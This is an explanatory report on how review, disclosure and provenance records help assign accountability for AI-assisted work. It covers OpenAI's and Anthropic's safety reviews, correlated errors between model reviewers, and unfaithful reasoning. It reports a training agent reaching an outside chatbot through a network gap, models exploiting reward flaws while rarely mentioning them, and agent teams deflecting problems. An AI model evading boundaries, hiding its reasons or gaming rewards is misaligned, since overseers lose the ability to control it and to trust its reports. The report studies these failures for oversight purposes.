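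In a small experiment within the survey, respondents read about a faulty procedure that led to a serious injury, and the researchers randomly varied who had written and checked it. When nobody had reviewed an AI draft, 56% blamed the company's leaders or its safety department. The share was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed an AI draft. Adding a review can thus reduce the blame on a company's leaders, even though the review in this scenario missed the fault. This gives companies much more reason to have drafts reviewed than to make sure the reviews are good.

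### OpenAI's move toward safety cases

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases for their own models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, which in effect asks them to answer for it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and feedback) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

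OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the document divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of its parent foundation's board oversees them.

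Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, the advisory group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects them. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, so this may change (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The group's members may have had no part in training a model, but they work for the company that wants to release it, a conflict that regulators in aviation or nuclear power don't have.

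OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. An assessor who sees only what the company selects can check the evidence in a safety case but may miss evidence left out of it.

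A recent incident shows why an assessor would want that access. On September 20 an AI agent in training used a gap in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

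That figure would be good evidence that staff can stop a model quickly once they decide to, but poor evidence that a model can't stay online for more than 35 seconds, because it is measured only from the order to stop. OpenAI now halts a job automatically when it detects a connection, which should remove most of the human delay but doesn't shorten the minutes before detection. A model asked to draft the case from a list of safeguards could easily put the 35-second figure under the wrong claim, where the sentence would read just as well.

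OpenAI also uses models to look for defeaters by experiment. Groups of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet or break through the boundaries around them. Engineers can repeat any attack that succeeds and close the gap. A lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence, since the models might lack the skill or not be trying their hardest.

Requiring a review before each stage settles who must be satisfied, but not who drafts the documents they read. Under OpenAI's September proposal, a training run would have to wait for its safety documentation, so whoever writes the documentation would be under pressure to conclude that the run is safe. If a model writes it, the names of the people who chose each claim and tried to disprove it would help the advisory group more than a label saying that a model wrote it. A model may also do some of the reviewing, as Claude did for Anthropic's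 August 2026 risk report.

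## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and its review by Claude

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks that its AI models posed as of July 15. Like a safety case, the report contains safety claims and supporting evidence. It also includes a review by Claude Mythos 5, one of the models it covers. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, later reviewed two sections of the report. Readers can therefore compare how a company's own model and people outside the company checked the same document.

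### What Claude found in 24 minutes

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave an instance (one running copy) of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew, left things out or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes.

This was a sensible question to give a model, because checking a draft against the company's own records mostly takes access and patience, while judging whether a risk is low takes expertise and a good deal of guesswork. Outsiders usually can't see the records, and employees may be too busy to check them patiently.

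Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It then called the section candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data.
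- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended. Claude thought the company could have published an abstract version.

The leak matters because a model that has trained on a test may do well by remembering it. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude's review cites a later passage of the same report in which Anthropic admits that its filters had let some test transcripts through for several generations of models without anyone noticing. A careful outsider could have connected the two passages, but only someone with inside access could have judged the redacted incident or told the public, as Claude also did, that senior people had disagreed about raising the official risk level. US audit rules require auditors to record such disagreements on significant matters in the audit file.

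Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said that expanding on the overly reassuring part and the failed mechanism would have been worthwhile with more time, but it released the report without doing so, and the incident stayed redacted.

Printing an unanswered criticism is much better than deleting it, but readers have to make the correction themselves, and those who skip the review get the reassuring version. Lack of time only partly excuses leaving the criticism unanswered, because a company can run a 24-minute review on an early draft, weeks before the deadline, and again after each revision.

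Claude's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, because Anthropic's staff could check each criticism against the records, and they agreed with all three. Claude's judgment of "largely faithful" covers everything it didn't object to, and depends on whether it searched the right channels and understood what it found. A list of the files and messages Claude opened would help readers judge that. The declared conflict of interest helps less, because it gives readers a reason for caution but no way to know whether the conflict affected the review.

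### Who drafted the report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, lists four people as the main report's authors and two others as internal reviewers, so a reader with a question about a claim knows whom to ask.

Neither The Next Web nor thezvi says who drafted the August 2026 report or whether a model wrote any of it. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its products, so it may well have helped write the report too, though this is a guess. If it did, Claude was partly reviewing its own work.

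Even if people wrote every sentence of the report, Claude models produced some of its evidence. For example, to check whether contractors had misused its models while certain safety filters were off, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the messages in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

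The staff were therefore checking whether Sonnet had flagged transcripts wrongly. To find what it had missed, they would have needed to read transcripts it had not flagged. Reading a few hundred at random would hardly help if misuse is rare, but they could have added known examples of misuse and counted how many Sonnet flagged. When Mythos 5 then reviewed the report, it was checking conclusions based partly on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts.

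### What METR was able to check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot, when Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR also had an unredacted text when it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March (METR, 2026).

METR's most critical review came in May 2026 and covered one section of Anthropic's February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR also cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated.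 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of any reports of such automation supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have passed the section, while checking only the reasoning might have led them to conclude wrongly that the model was dangerous.

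For this work Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that both the report and the review make claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In both March and May, METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. An appendix explained how the two differed. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic was prepared to change in response, which a single final version wouldn't show.

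METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the section on models acting against people's intentions. Claude's review seems to have covered the same section, judging by the passages it cites. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examined the section on AI speeding up AI research.

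| | Claude | METR, October | METR, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section | Misalignment, apparently | Misalignment | Automated research |
| Material | Internal messages, documents and code | The internal report only | The private report, other internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Effort | 24 minutes | "Relatively lightweight" | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Anthropic's control | Chose the question and published the answer | Could veto or redact, and did neither | Could redact non-public information, and did |

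The effort and interviews in the last column belong to a wider study that METR published on the same day, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. At 40 hours a week, that study took about 1,100 working hours. Comparing this with 24 minutes exaggerates the difference, because a model can read hundreds of pages in the time a person needs for a few. The more important difference is that METR's staff could interview people, analyze the data, and return with better questions.

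In November METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold of AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

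METR's figures are also uncertain. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. People can reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but leaving the company's doubts out of the public version is harder to defend.

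Anthropic had asked Claude to look for exactly this kind of gap. A model given both the private and public texts should find it easily, since comparing them requires no statistics. But the published criticisms concern the section on misalignment, so Claude may never have compared the two versions of the section on research. An independent reviewer can also miss a flaw by looking at a different section.

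### Independent people and independent evidence

METR is independent of the August report's drafters and took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also discloses that several AI companies have given it access and model use for its work. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has some reason to stay on good terms with them, but METR's findings in May and November suggest that this didn't make it timid.

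Claude is much less independent than METR's October reviewers. Anthropic trained it, chose its question and decided whether anyone would see the answer. But METR's reviewers had only the internal report, while Claude could look at the company's records and might have found an omitted incident in a Slack channel.

A company can get both kinds of independence by giving outsiders the access it gives its own model, and the November study came much closer to this. The remaining problem is that outsiders can't publish everything they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to reveal that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't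 discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they still have to take on trust.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. METR's reviews followed two to three months later, too late to change what people had read in August. Claude's review was ready in time, but it would have been more useful if Anthropic had acted on it.

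### When two checks miss the same flaws

A second check helps only with flaws that the first one missed. If each check misses 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. But a similar checker is likely to miss many of the same flaws as the first, so the share that both miss is probably higher than 4%.

Let *p* be the share of flaws that each check misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. Then

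P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The *p*² term is the share of flaws that both checks would miss if they were independent, and the rest is the increase due to their correlation. With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. So 12% of flaws get past both checks, three times the 4% expected from independent checks.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by the first check, out of 100 flaws | Of those, caught by the second | Missed by both |
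|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check is worth half as much as an independent one. It still catches eight flaws, so it's well worth running if it takes 24 minutes. But it would be a mistake to count it as a full second opinion and skip the other reviewer.

A weaker reviewer can then be the better choice. A reviewer who misses half of all flaws, independently of the first check, would leave 10 of the 100 undetected. The related model, which misses only 20% on its own, would leave 12. Even the doctors who missed two-thirds of the errors in drafted replies to patients would leave only about 13 if their misses were also independent.

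People's misses are rarely fully independent either. Some flaws are hard for everybody to catch, and two experts who trained in the same field may share assumptions. So 4% is too optimistic for most pairs of human reviewers too. The important question is whether two related models share more misses than a model and a person do.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Researchers have measured the overlap mostly on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also tended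 to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

That 60% can't go into the formula above because it covers only questions both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often both are wrong. It still shows that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks. An area chair with two AI-written referee reports has the same problem.

Using another company's model instead of Claude would probably reduce the overlap but not remove it, and Anthropic would have to show its internal messages to a competitor's model.

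Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. If this continues, a second model will catch a smaller share of the mistakes the first one misses, although the first may miss fewer in total.

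Some of this preference is harmless, because a strong model that prefers its own answer is often right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated harmless from harmful preference by using mathematics, factual questions and code, whose answers could be checked. Better models were generally better judges. The harmful preference remained when the judge itself had answered the question wrong, though having the model reason at length before judging reduced it. This is encouraging for a reviewer like Claude, which had 24 minutes to work through the records, but a second opinion is most needed when the judge itself is wrong.

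All three studies predate the models of late 2026, and none tested a model that could search a company's files. In the earlier experiment on safety cases, the models' ratings barely agreed, but models can rate a case differently and still all overlook the same missing hazard.

Anthropic could measure the relevant overlap by planting 50 errors in a draft, such as a changed figure or a deleted incident. Claude and a few employees would review the draft separately, and Anthropic would count the errors each missed. The formula would then give a correlation for the actual task.

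### Agents that leave the checking to each other

The calculation also assumes that each reviewer tries as hard as it would alone. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore or deflect problems.

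In an invented example, two checkers each miss 20% of flaws when working alone and 35% when they know about each other. If their misses are independent, about 12% of flaws get past both, the same share as in the earlier example with correlated misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 24% get past both, more than the 20% that one checker working alone would miss.

Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help the teams, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. This matters for companies that use several models in sequence. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, other Claude models review code changes and monitor the agents, and Mythos 5 reviewed the report on how well this arrangement works. If each model relies on the others to catch problems, adding another model may do little to improve safety.

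Nobody can fine an AI agent or take away its license, so the safety lead's effect can't come from accountability. It probably comes from making clear whose job it is to check. Human teams may need that clarity too, since all three lawyers who signed the motion in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* were accountable for it and none of them looked up the cases.

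## Disclosure statements and provenance records

Disclosure statements and provenance records can help a second reviewer, whether a person or a model, work out whose judgment a draft contains. The submitter writes a disclosure statement, usually after finishing the work, to declare what they used AI for. Software captures a provenance record during the work, so the record depends less on the submitter's memory and honesty.

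### Two statements about one essay

Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, wrote an essay with Claude about how they had analyzed more than 8,000 letters to the SEC. He kept 26 numbered versions and the whole conversation. In *Who wrote this?*, Zach uses these records to work out who contributed what.

A yes-or-no disclosure for the essay might be "The author used AI tools to write this article." That is true, but it would be equally true if Zach had typed one sentence and published the result unread. A contribution statement for the same essay could look like this:

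| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who framed it? | Zach chose the topic and angles and set rules for the style |
| Who drafted it? | Claude typed about 72% of the final words, Zach's edits account for 26% and an outside editor's for 2% |
| Who checked it? | Zach read successive drafts and flagged errors, Claude looked up sources, and the editor marked up a late draft |
| Who decided? | Zach, including on three of the editor's changes that Claude had held back for him |

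From this breakdown, a reviewer knows whom to ask about the choice of angle, and that somebody compared the essay with the letters. For example, one draft described three letter writers as chief executives or finance chiefs. Zach noticed that their letters didn't give those titles, and Claude traced them to a submission form that readers would never see. Many journals already ask human co-authors for a similar breakdown, using a list of 14 contributor roles called CRediT.

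Zach counted 83 substantive changes between versions and attributed 87% of them to people. He and Claude classified the changes themselves, and the count leaves out every choice in Claude's first draft that nobody changed. About 41% of that draft survived, and the surviving text makes up 24% of the final essay. A reviewer would especially want to know whether Zach had weighed those surviving choices or had not noticed them.

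### What journals and conferences ask for

Most disclosure rules call for something close to a one-sentence statement. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences have disclosure rules, 29 of which borrow closely from a professional society's policy. None of the four main societies specifies which details a statement must contain. Sample wording from one of them, the ACM, begins "ChatGPT was utilized to generate sections of this Work".

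Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability came near the bottom. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when the author led and checked its work closely. Disclosing only that AI was involved therefore leaves out much of what readers use to decide whether its involvement matters.

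Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to sort 13,867 disclosure statements. They found statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. At ICLR, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing text and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. These disclosures could be accurate, since far more people use AI for editing. But only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements accepted responsibility for the AI-assisted work, which 71% of the survey respondents expected authors to do.

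One three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It says that no AI model contributed to the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that the authors accept full responsibility for the content. Shared authorship does not account for the repetition, and a detector classified the statement as AI-generated. These claims may be true of some of the papers, but the statement gives a referee almost no reason to believe them of any particular one.

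Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template that asks authors to list the important tasks they used AI for, the important tasks they did not, and how they checked the results. In their own paper, they disclose that Claude Code helped speed up the program that extracted the statements, and that they checked its code by hand. Given an answer like that, a referee can ask about the check. But authors can paste in a template as easily as any other statement, so the useful part is what they have to write themselves.

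### How much use authors leave undeclared

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and that nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Yet of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, only 76 disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025. They estimated from word patterns that AI's share of the text was roughly 17% at that time, about 40 times the disclosure rate.

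The true gap is probably smaller. The ratio compares a share of text with a share of papers, and He and Bu counted disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments, although some journals want them in a separate section before the references. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. They were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. This pattern and ICLR's 64% suggest that authors disclose more often when the manuscript has an obvious place for it, though ICLR's authors also work on AI and may be less embarrassed about using it.

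Having a policy seems to matter less. About 70% of journals had one, and two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use in He and Bu's sample came from those journals, roughly what chance would produce if papers were spread evenly across journals. He and Bu also found that AI use grew equally fast with and without a policy, but this is a weak criticism of policies that permit AI and only ask authors to declare it.

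Detectors also miss some AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in JAMA Network Open by March 2025, while only a few articles disclosed AI use. But the detector flagged just 40% of the papers that did disclose it. If authors who didn't disclose AI use used it in the same way as those who did, and the false-positive rate was between zero and 2.2%, the highest monthly rate before AI tools became popular, the true share of articles with some AI use would be about 24% to 28%. The assumption that both groups used AI in the same way is shaky, because authors who used it heavily may be the least willing to disclose it.

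*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 200 articles that a detector had flagged for AI use and found that 96.5% of their authors had not disclosed any.

### Why people stay silent

People who disclose that they used AI are trusted less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that this happened however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or mandatory. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarizes the study's 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned of AI grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed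 it.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann traced the loss of trust to a belief that the person works in an unusual way, is less committed to the job and is less authentic. Some of this is reasonable, since polish is weaker evidence of effort when AI supplied it. A reviewer who trusts the submitter less may also check more carefully, which is one purpose of disclosure. But the reader should also give credit when a person has actually checked the work, and participants in these experiments apparently gave too little to offset the loss of trust.

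The same experiments found that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes their AI use. Whether silence pays therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Let *D* be the trust a person loses by disclosing, *E* the trust they lose if exposed, and *q* the chance of exposure. Staying silent costs *q* × *E* on average, so it is the better gamble whenever

*q* < *D* / *E*

If an author loses twice as much trust when found to have used AI without saying so as when disclosing it, the author loses less trust on average by staying silent as long as the chance of being found out is below 50%. That chance is probably far lower for an author who lightly edits a model's draft.

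Making disclosure compulsory does not remove *D*, but a penalty for hiding AI use can increase *E*. Without evidence to support the penalty, such as ICML obtained by using hidden phrases, *q* will stay close to zero. If the detector is unreliable, higher penalties would also punish people who wrote everything themselves. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an advance disclosure can protect authors, because they can cite it when a detector exaggerates how much AI they used.

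Other proposals are meant to reduce *D*. Schilke and Reimann recommend that employers treat AI use as normal and legitimate. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help from referees during review, since these disclosures may reveal that an author is not a native English speaker. This would protect authors from bias without hiding anything referees need to judge the experiments. Hiding a disclosure that a model proposed the hypothesis would be harder to justify.

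How much a disclosure reduces trust may also depend on what readers suspect without one. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research summaries without a disclosure speculated about whether AI had written them, while a disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles, also found that some disclosures do not reduce trust. If readers increasingly suspect AI everywhere, an honest disclosure may reduce trust less than it did in 2025.

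### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure mainly when nobody has checked the AI's text. Under Article 50(4), an organization that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

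This rule has applied since August 2, 2026. A recent amendment gave providers of existing AI systems until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but the extension did not cover Article 50(4), according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

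The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a demanding standard for review. One or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Correcting the grammar, having another AI system review the text, or approving it after a quick look doesn't count. If someone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has signed off, the exemption from the transparency obligations no longer applies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

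Suppose a city newspaper has a model summarize a council decision on parking charges. The newspaper doesn't have to label the summary if an editor compares it with the decision and can reject it, but must label it if the editor only fixes a comma. If a model rewrites the summary to fit a smaller space after the editor has checked it, the newspaper has to check it again or label it.

The guidelines give academic peer review as an example of human review. A referee who pastes in a model's report has presumably not provided human review, so the exemption could depend on how honestly the referees worked. The rule doesn't cover most of the work that code reviewers, auditors and safety assessors check, because it applies only to published text and excludes internal documents.

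The exemption makes a missing label hard for readers to interpret. *Who has to say it was AI?*, a research project on European newsrooms, notes that an unlabeled article may be the work of a person, fall outside the rule or qualify for the exemption. Compliance depends on what happened inside the newsroom, which outsiders can't see. An outlet that fears losing readers' trust also has a reason to claim that it reviewed everything.

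Written records could make such claims easier to check. HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a March draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which publishers relying on the exemption were expected to document their procedures as evidence of human oversight. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the final code, which the Commission judged adequate in July, also has publishers set up internal processes and documentation. A documented procedure shows a regulator what an editor was supposed to do, but the regulator would need something like a marked-up draft or a list of the facts the editor checked to find out whether the editor did it.

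### What provenance tools capture

Provenance tools record the work as it happens. In the earlier example of a payment program that retries a failed charge three times, several tools could each record part of how the program was written.

| Record | Contents | Who or what captures it, and when | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit metadata | Names, dates, description, sometimes the AI tool | Git, the version-control program, when someone saves a change | A hash (digital fingerprint) that reveals later edits, and sometimes a signature |
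| Line-level attribution | Which lines a model wrote, and which model | The coding tool, as the agent edits | Access controls on the repository |
| Agent session log | Prompts, replies, commands and test results | The agent's software, during the session | Access controls on the computer or the vendor's server |
| Build attestation | Fingerprints of the code and the finished program | The build service, when it makes the program | A cryptographic signature |
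| Content credentials | The device or software behind a file, and its edits | The camera or editing program, on saving | A signature tied to the file's contents |
| Writing-process log | Typing, pasting and earlier versions | The word processor, during writing | Access controls on the provider's server |

**Commit metadata** proves little by itself because Git accepts any name a user enters. A signature is further evidence that someone with a particular key made the commit. Some agents add a line naming themselves, but users can switch this off. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that developers can also lose these lines by accident when they combine commits or copy code. Jarmak could establish only a minimum of 14.5% when measuring AI authorship this way. The metadata takes seconds to read and exposes little beyond names and email addresses.

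**Line-level attribution** is more precise. Agent Trace, an open format that the company Cursor published in early 2026, records whether a range of lines came from a human, an AI model or both, and can link to the conversation that produced it. The open-source tool git-ai stores similar information in notes attached to each commit and is designed to preserve it when developers reorganize their commits. Git doesn't share these notes automatically, so a colleague's copy of the repository may lack them.

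Such a record shows who or what entered the line that sets the limit to three, which may differ from who chose the number. The tool attributes the line to the agent if the engineer told the agent to use three, but to the engineer if they read "three" in a chatbot's reply and typed it in. A reviewer can scan colored lines quickly, but an employer could misuse them to rank staff by how much they type.

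Session logs are the best place to find out who chose the retry limit. If the engineer asked only for a more reliable checkout and the agent's first draft already had three retries, the engineer did not specify the limit. But an engineer can delete the log, edit an unprotected copy, or work out the change in one session and submit a cleaner log from another. Logs may also contain passwords, customer data and questions that would embarrass the employee who asked them. They can be very long, and a 50,000-word log would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute.

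An in-toto **build attestation** is a signed statement about a step in making software, such as which version of the code went into a program. SLSA, a related security standard, sets levels for how well the build service must protect these statements from tampering. If the shop's customers check the signature, they can be confident that the program came from the reviewed code, provided nobody has compromised the build service. Software can make this check in seconds, and the statement reveals little more than the names of internal systems, but it can be entirely correct even if nobody read the change it covers.

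**Content credentials** follow a standard called C2PA and mostly apply to images, video and audio. A safety assessor could use them to check that a photograph of a pump test came from a particular camera and see which edits the software recorded. Screenshots and some websites remove the credentials. A valid signature can also be misleading. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got it to sign an image it had not captured. Even a genuine photograph may show a staged test. The credentials are quick to read, but they can reveal the photographer's identity and location unless someone removes those details.

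The EU's rule on machine-readable marks will put more provenance information into AI-generated files. It will not help with pull requests, because the Commission's guidelines exclude source code, as Reed Smith notes.

Writing-process logs can show whether a text was written sentence by sentence or pasted in all at once. Zach mentions that GPTZero, a detection company, sells a product that replays a document's history and analyzes typing patterns. Such logs can mislead a reviewer, since a cheat can retype a model's text by hand and an honest author's log may look suspicious. Zach dictated most of his instructions and typed very little, so a typing log would show almost none of his thinking. The logs also store abandoned sentences that writers may want to keep private, and replaying a long document takes a reviewer hours.

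*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that tracking provenance in fact-checking is not feasible when editors and AI systems repeatedly revise a text. Zach managed it for one essay, with almost no extra effort, by saving a version whenever the text changed hands. But he controlled the file and had a strong interest in the result. A newsroom where five people paste text between three programs would lose track of who wrote what much sooner.

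### Involvement without understanding

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show what the human understood. Suppose two engineers have identical logs, in which each sends the agent three messages: "make the checkout more reliable", "why three retries?" and "add a test for that". One reads the agent's answer about retries, notices that it doesn't account for cards the bank has refused, and decides to accept that for now. The other asks about retries because a colleague always does, and doesn't read the answer.

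The number of messages is also a poor guide, because an expert may need one precise instruction while a confused beginner may need forty. Edits are unreliable too, since the doctors changed faulty replies to patients without correcting the medical errors. Even Zach's useful distinction between typing words and causing changes covers only what a person did.

Logs may become less informative once reviewers start to rely on them. Zach suggests grading students on the instructions and corrections they give a model, and has tried an early version of this. It is a sensible way to teach people to direct AI. But a student who knows about the grading can ask another chatbot for objections and paste them into the recorded session, and a reviewer could not tell from the log who or what did the critical thinking.

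### A model's account of its own reasons

Session logs may also contain the reasoning a model writes before it answers, where a reviewer could hope to find an explanation for the three retries. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning includes what actually influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning included the hint.

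"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models acknowledge in their written reasoning that they used a hint to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

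An agent might set a retry limit of three because an old file in the project used three, and then write that three balances reliability against delay. That might even be a good argument for the number, but a reviewer who relied on it would wrongly think that anyone had weighed reliability against delay when setting the limit.

Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may acknowledge more. The questions were also easy enough that the models could use a hint without writing anything about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. The reasoning behind a long proof or a complicated repair may therefore be better evidence than the reasoning behind a small choice such as a retry limit. But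 reviewers often see only a summary of the reasoning, which another model may have written.

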